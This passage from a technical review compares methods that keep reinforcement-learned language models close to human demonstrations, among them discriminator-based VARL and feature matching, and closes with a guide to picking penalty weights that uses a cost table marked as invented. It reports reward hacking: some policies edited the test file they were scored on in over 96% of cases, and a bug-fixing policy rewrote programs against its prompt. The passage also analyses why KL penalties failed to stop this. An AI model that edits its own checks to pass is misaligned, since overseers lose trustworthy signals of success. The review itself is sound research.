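| – with Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6 | 46.9 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Mistral, extra GPT-4 answers | 46.4 | 35.2 | 22.6 | 16.2 |
| – with Self-Rewarding PPO | 49.4 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3, extra GPT-4 answers | 31.5 | 47.3 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| – with Self-Rewarding PPO | 45.4 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 23.5 |

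Self-Rewarding PPO improved instruction following in all three cases. It raised the first Mistral model's average over four tests from 30.0 to 32.4. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues instead extended cloning from two passes to six, the average fell to 24.2. The conversation results are weaker. With the extra GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate rose but the length-corrected win rate fell slightly, so the gain probably came from longer answers. For Llama 3 without those answers, accuracy on graduate-level science questions with reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

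Zhang, Qiu and colleagues warn that the reward generalises poorly if the base model is weak, the demonstrations are bad or the clone has overfitted. Assigning the reward token by token also caused problems with length. Because the method has no separate task reward, a developer who wants policies to pass tests would have to add one. The experiments measure benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the policies predict the demonstrators better or worse than the clone.

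### Training against a discriminator

Damani and colleagues combine a task reward with a network that tries to tell people's outputs from the policy's. Their method is called VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. In each round, the training program

1. samples eight outputs from the policy for each prompt and checks whether they are correct;
2. gives incorrect outputs a reward of 0, and correct ones a reward equal to the discriminator's probability that a person wrote them;
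3. updates the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely;
4. trains the discriminator on demonstrations and the policy's correct outputs, unless it already classifies more than 80% of the latest outputs correctly.

If h(z) and π(z) are the frequencies of some feature z among demonstrations and among the policy's correct outputs, the ideal discriminator gives

D(z) = h(z) / [h(z) + π(z)]

Suppose 60% of people fix a bug in style A and 40% in style B, while the policy uses A 95% of the time. A correct fix then gets a reward of 0.39 in style A and 0.89 in style B, so training shifts the policy back towards B. When the policy uses each style as often as people do, both rewards are 0.5. A fixed reward for small edits would lack this correction and could push the policy to make smaller edits than people do.

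In bug fixing, the discriminator was given only the finished programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as reinforcement learning on the tests alone, and its edits were close in size to human fixes. The policy trained on tests alone rewrote programs, although its prompt told it not to. Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. For the program with the misplaced `.sort()`, the cloned model corrected the operator but left the sort where it was. The policy trained on tests alone wrote a new program that was also wrong, and VARL fixed both errors with small edits.

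For stories, the task reward was a language model's choice between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a stronger model with a different prompt. Reinforcement learning without the discriminator did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent elsewhere. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. These features overlap with the summaries of plot, style and tone given to the discriminator, so this result partly measures what VARL was trained to do.

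In the third task, the policy had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return its solution along with an unchanged test file. The training reward was based on the returned test file, so the policy could pass by editing it. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the true reward did, and the resulting policy edited the tests in 1% of cases. Policies trained by reinforcement learning without the discriminator edited them in more than 96% of cases, with or without a KL penalty towards the cloned model.

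Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then collapsed. A possible explanation comes from the formula for D. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them hacked the tests. If 10% of the policy's passing outputs are also hacks, the ideal discriminator gives 0.5 to both hacked and honest solutions. A hack that always passes then earns 0.5, while an honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time earns 0.1 on average. Once 90% of passing outputs are hacks, a hack earns 0.1 and an honest attempt earns 0.18 on average. This does not explain the final hacking rate of 1%, since an exact match to the demonstrations would leave it near 10%.

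Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, which lets a hacked output stay close to the cloned model. The penalties were also very weak. At the largest β, 0.01, raising the probability of a hack from 10% to 100% adds a penalty of 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. A stronger penalty would hold back legitimate progress as well as hacking, because ideal training raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, hacked or not.

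In this task, the policy did much worse when Damani and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them. With addition, a hack still earned reward for passing. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

VARL is harder to run than a KL penalty. The discriminator can rely on superficial differences. When given whole stories, it relied mainly on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Mixing old outputs into the discriminator's training data made training more stable, but Damani and colleagues say it did not eliminate the instability.

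### What VARL leaves unknown about likelihood

VARL matches features by design, and Damani and colleagues do not report the likelihood of the human demonstrations. The forward KL between people and the policy splits into two parts:

KL(human ‖ policy) = KL between their features + average KL between outputs with the same features

For stories, the discriminator acts only on the first part, so a policy could match people's plots and tones perfectly while giving a very low probability to the sentences they write.

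Even for the features, a discriminator allows losses that likelihood would punish severely. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward of a policy that is always correct is

Σ h(z) π(z) / [h(z) + π(z)]

This is 0.5 for a perfect match. If people split 60/40 between styles A and B, it is 0.48 for an 80/20 policy and 0.375 for a policy that never uses B, even though the latter's forward KL is infinite. A fix in style B would then earn a reward of 1, but the policy never produces one, so training has nothing to reinforce. Damani and colleagues deliberately chose a bounded reward. Using the discriminator's log-odds instead would correspond to KL(policy ‖ human), but log-odds can be negative, so a correct output could earn less than an incorrect one.

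Evaluators could close this gap by scoring the 500 held-out human fixes under the starting model, the policy trained only on tests, and VARL. They would have to sample many reasoning traces per fix. VARL could plausibly score well, since it kept making small edits, but matching the lengths of human edits does not show that it predicts which edits people make.

### Matching features while measuring likelihood

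*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) reports held-out cross-entropy alongside task performance. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning, uses a frozen copy of the model to turn each text into a vector of internal activations. Training minimises the squared distance between the average vector of the policy's continuations and that of the reference texts. Each sampled continuation gets more reward for resembling the reference text and less for resembling the policy's other samples. When the continuation is a single token and each possible token has its own feature, the method minimises the squared differences between the policy's probabilities and the true ones.

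The table gives the best results for each method. Reinforcement learning used unit tests as the reward for code, and for translation it used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. COMET is another measure of translation quality.

| Method | Code: cross-entropy | Problems solved | Translation: cross-entropy | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.338 | 48.4% | 1.870 | 0.644 |
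| Behavioural cloning | 0.289 | 48.3% | 1.782 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 53.5% | 2.454 | 0.697 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.389 | 52.4% | 2.311 | 0.724 |
| Feature matching | 0.207 | 54.8% | 1.670 | 0.725 |

Reinforcement learning on the base model more than doubled the cross-entropy on code. Starting from a cloned model avoided most of this increase and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Feature matching did best on all four measures without using a task reward. It had a lower cross-entropy than behavioural cloning, which minimises cross-entropy directly, perhaps because the cloned model generalised less well from its training examples.

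The translation data, which people curated, are closer to human demonstrations than the coding solutions are. But in the translation experiments, the second reinforcement-learning run started from a cloned model with an oddly high cross-entropy of 2.647, far above the base model's, so reinforcement learning lowered cross-entropy in that run. Part of the rise in cross-entropy in the other runs may be due to format, since the reward-trained models mixed explanations into their code and added labels such as "Spanish:" to their translations.

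Jelassi and colleagues also varied the weight γ of an added likelihood term. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowered cross-entropy on code from about 0.25 to 0.21 and hardly changed accuracy, so there was essentially no trade-off within that range. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and compared continuations of only eight tokens during training, so it is unclear how well the method would work for long reasoning.

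Sometimes there are no demonstrations to match. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five people which of two videos of a simulated robot hand looked more human, and trained a reward model on about 1,000 comparisons per round. They scaled the model's score to the average size of the task reward and added the two. This makes movements look natural to raters, but it provides no human actions whose likelihood under the policy could be computed.

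### Choosing a setting

Most of these methods have a weight that sets how strongly they hold the policy back, and the right value depends on the task. To choose one, a developer can

1. train with a wide range of weights, for example with each about three times the next, and with several random seeds for each;
2. measure reward and demonstration likelihood for every policy, on data that training did not use;
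3. plot one against the other and discard every dominated policy, meaning one that another policy beats on one measure and at least equals on the other;
4. estimate what a failed task costs and what a loss of likelihood costs, and pick the policy with the lowest total;
5. score that policy again on fresh data, because the best of several noisy results is partly lucky.

Two studies show what such a sweep involves. *RL's Razor* trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted performance on the new task against forgetting. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) plotted the gain in reward at each KL value for every run, and repeated its runs with five seeds. Here, the chart should show demonstration likelihood instead of reverse KL. If the reward is a proxy, the chart should also show an independent measure of success instead of the reward.

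The next table contains invented results for a bug-fixing assistant trained with five penalties. The reference policy fixes 50% of bugs. A programmer loses 20 minutes to each failed fix, and reviewers spend k extra minutes per bug for each nat of lost likelihood. The average time lost per bug, in minutes, is therefore 20 × (share of bugs not fixed) − k × (change in likelihood).

| Policy (invented data) | Penalty β | Bugs fixed | Change in likelihood (nats per fix) | Cost if k = 0.2 | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 6 |
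|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 52% | +0.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Q | 0.3 | 60% | +0.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| R | 0.1 | 63% | −2.0 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| S | 0.03 | 68% | −2.5 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 21.4 |
| T | 0.01 | 67% | −6.0 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 42.6 |

Policy S dominates T because it fixes more bugs and loses less likelihood. Among P, Q, R and S, no policy dominates another. S gives the lowest total time if k is below about 0.6 minutes, Q if k is between 0.6 and 5.3, and P if k is higher. R never gives the lowest. Moving from Q to R adds three points of success and loses 2.2 nats, while moving from R to S adds five more points and loses only another 0.5 nats.

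If programs go into use without review, k is close to zero and the developer should choose S. If programmers have to read and maintain every fix, the developer needs to estimate k, for example by timing reviewers on passing fixes from several of the policies and measuring how review time changes as likelihood falls. If review takes about one minute longer per nat, the developer should choose Q, which fixes eight percentage points fewer bugs than S but takes 1.1 fewer minutes of programmer time per bug.

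Giving every nat of lost likelihood the same weight is a simplification. A policy can lose two nats because it now opens with a sentence of explanation, which barely affects reviewers, or because it rewrites whole programs, which may give them much more work. Developers should therefore find out why likelihood fell before deciding how much weight to give the loss, and should exclude any loss that refitting the temperature removes. Some failures should disqualify a policy outright. For example, developers should discard a policy that edits its own tests, whatever its reward and likelihood.

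With 500 test bugs, the standard error of each success rate is about two percentage points, so small differences may be noise and T may actually fix more bugs than S. T would still be a poor choice in this example, because one or two extra points of success would not make up for a further loss of 3.5 nats unless k were very small.

If no point on the curve offers an acceptable trade-off between reward and likelihood, a different method may offer a better one, as adding a likelihood term did for InstructGPT. Developers can plot several methods on the same chart and compare their likelihoods at equal reward.
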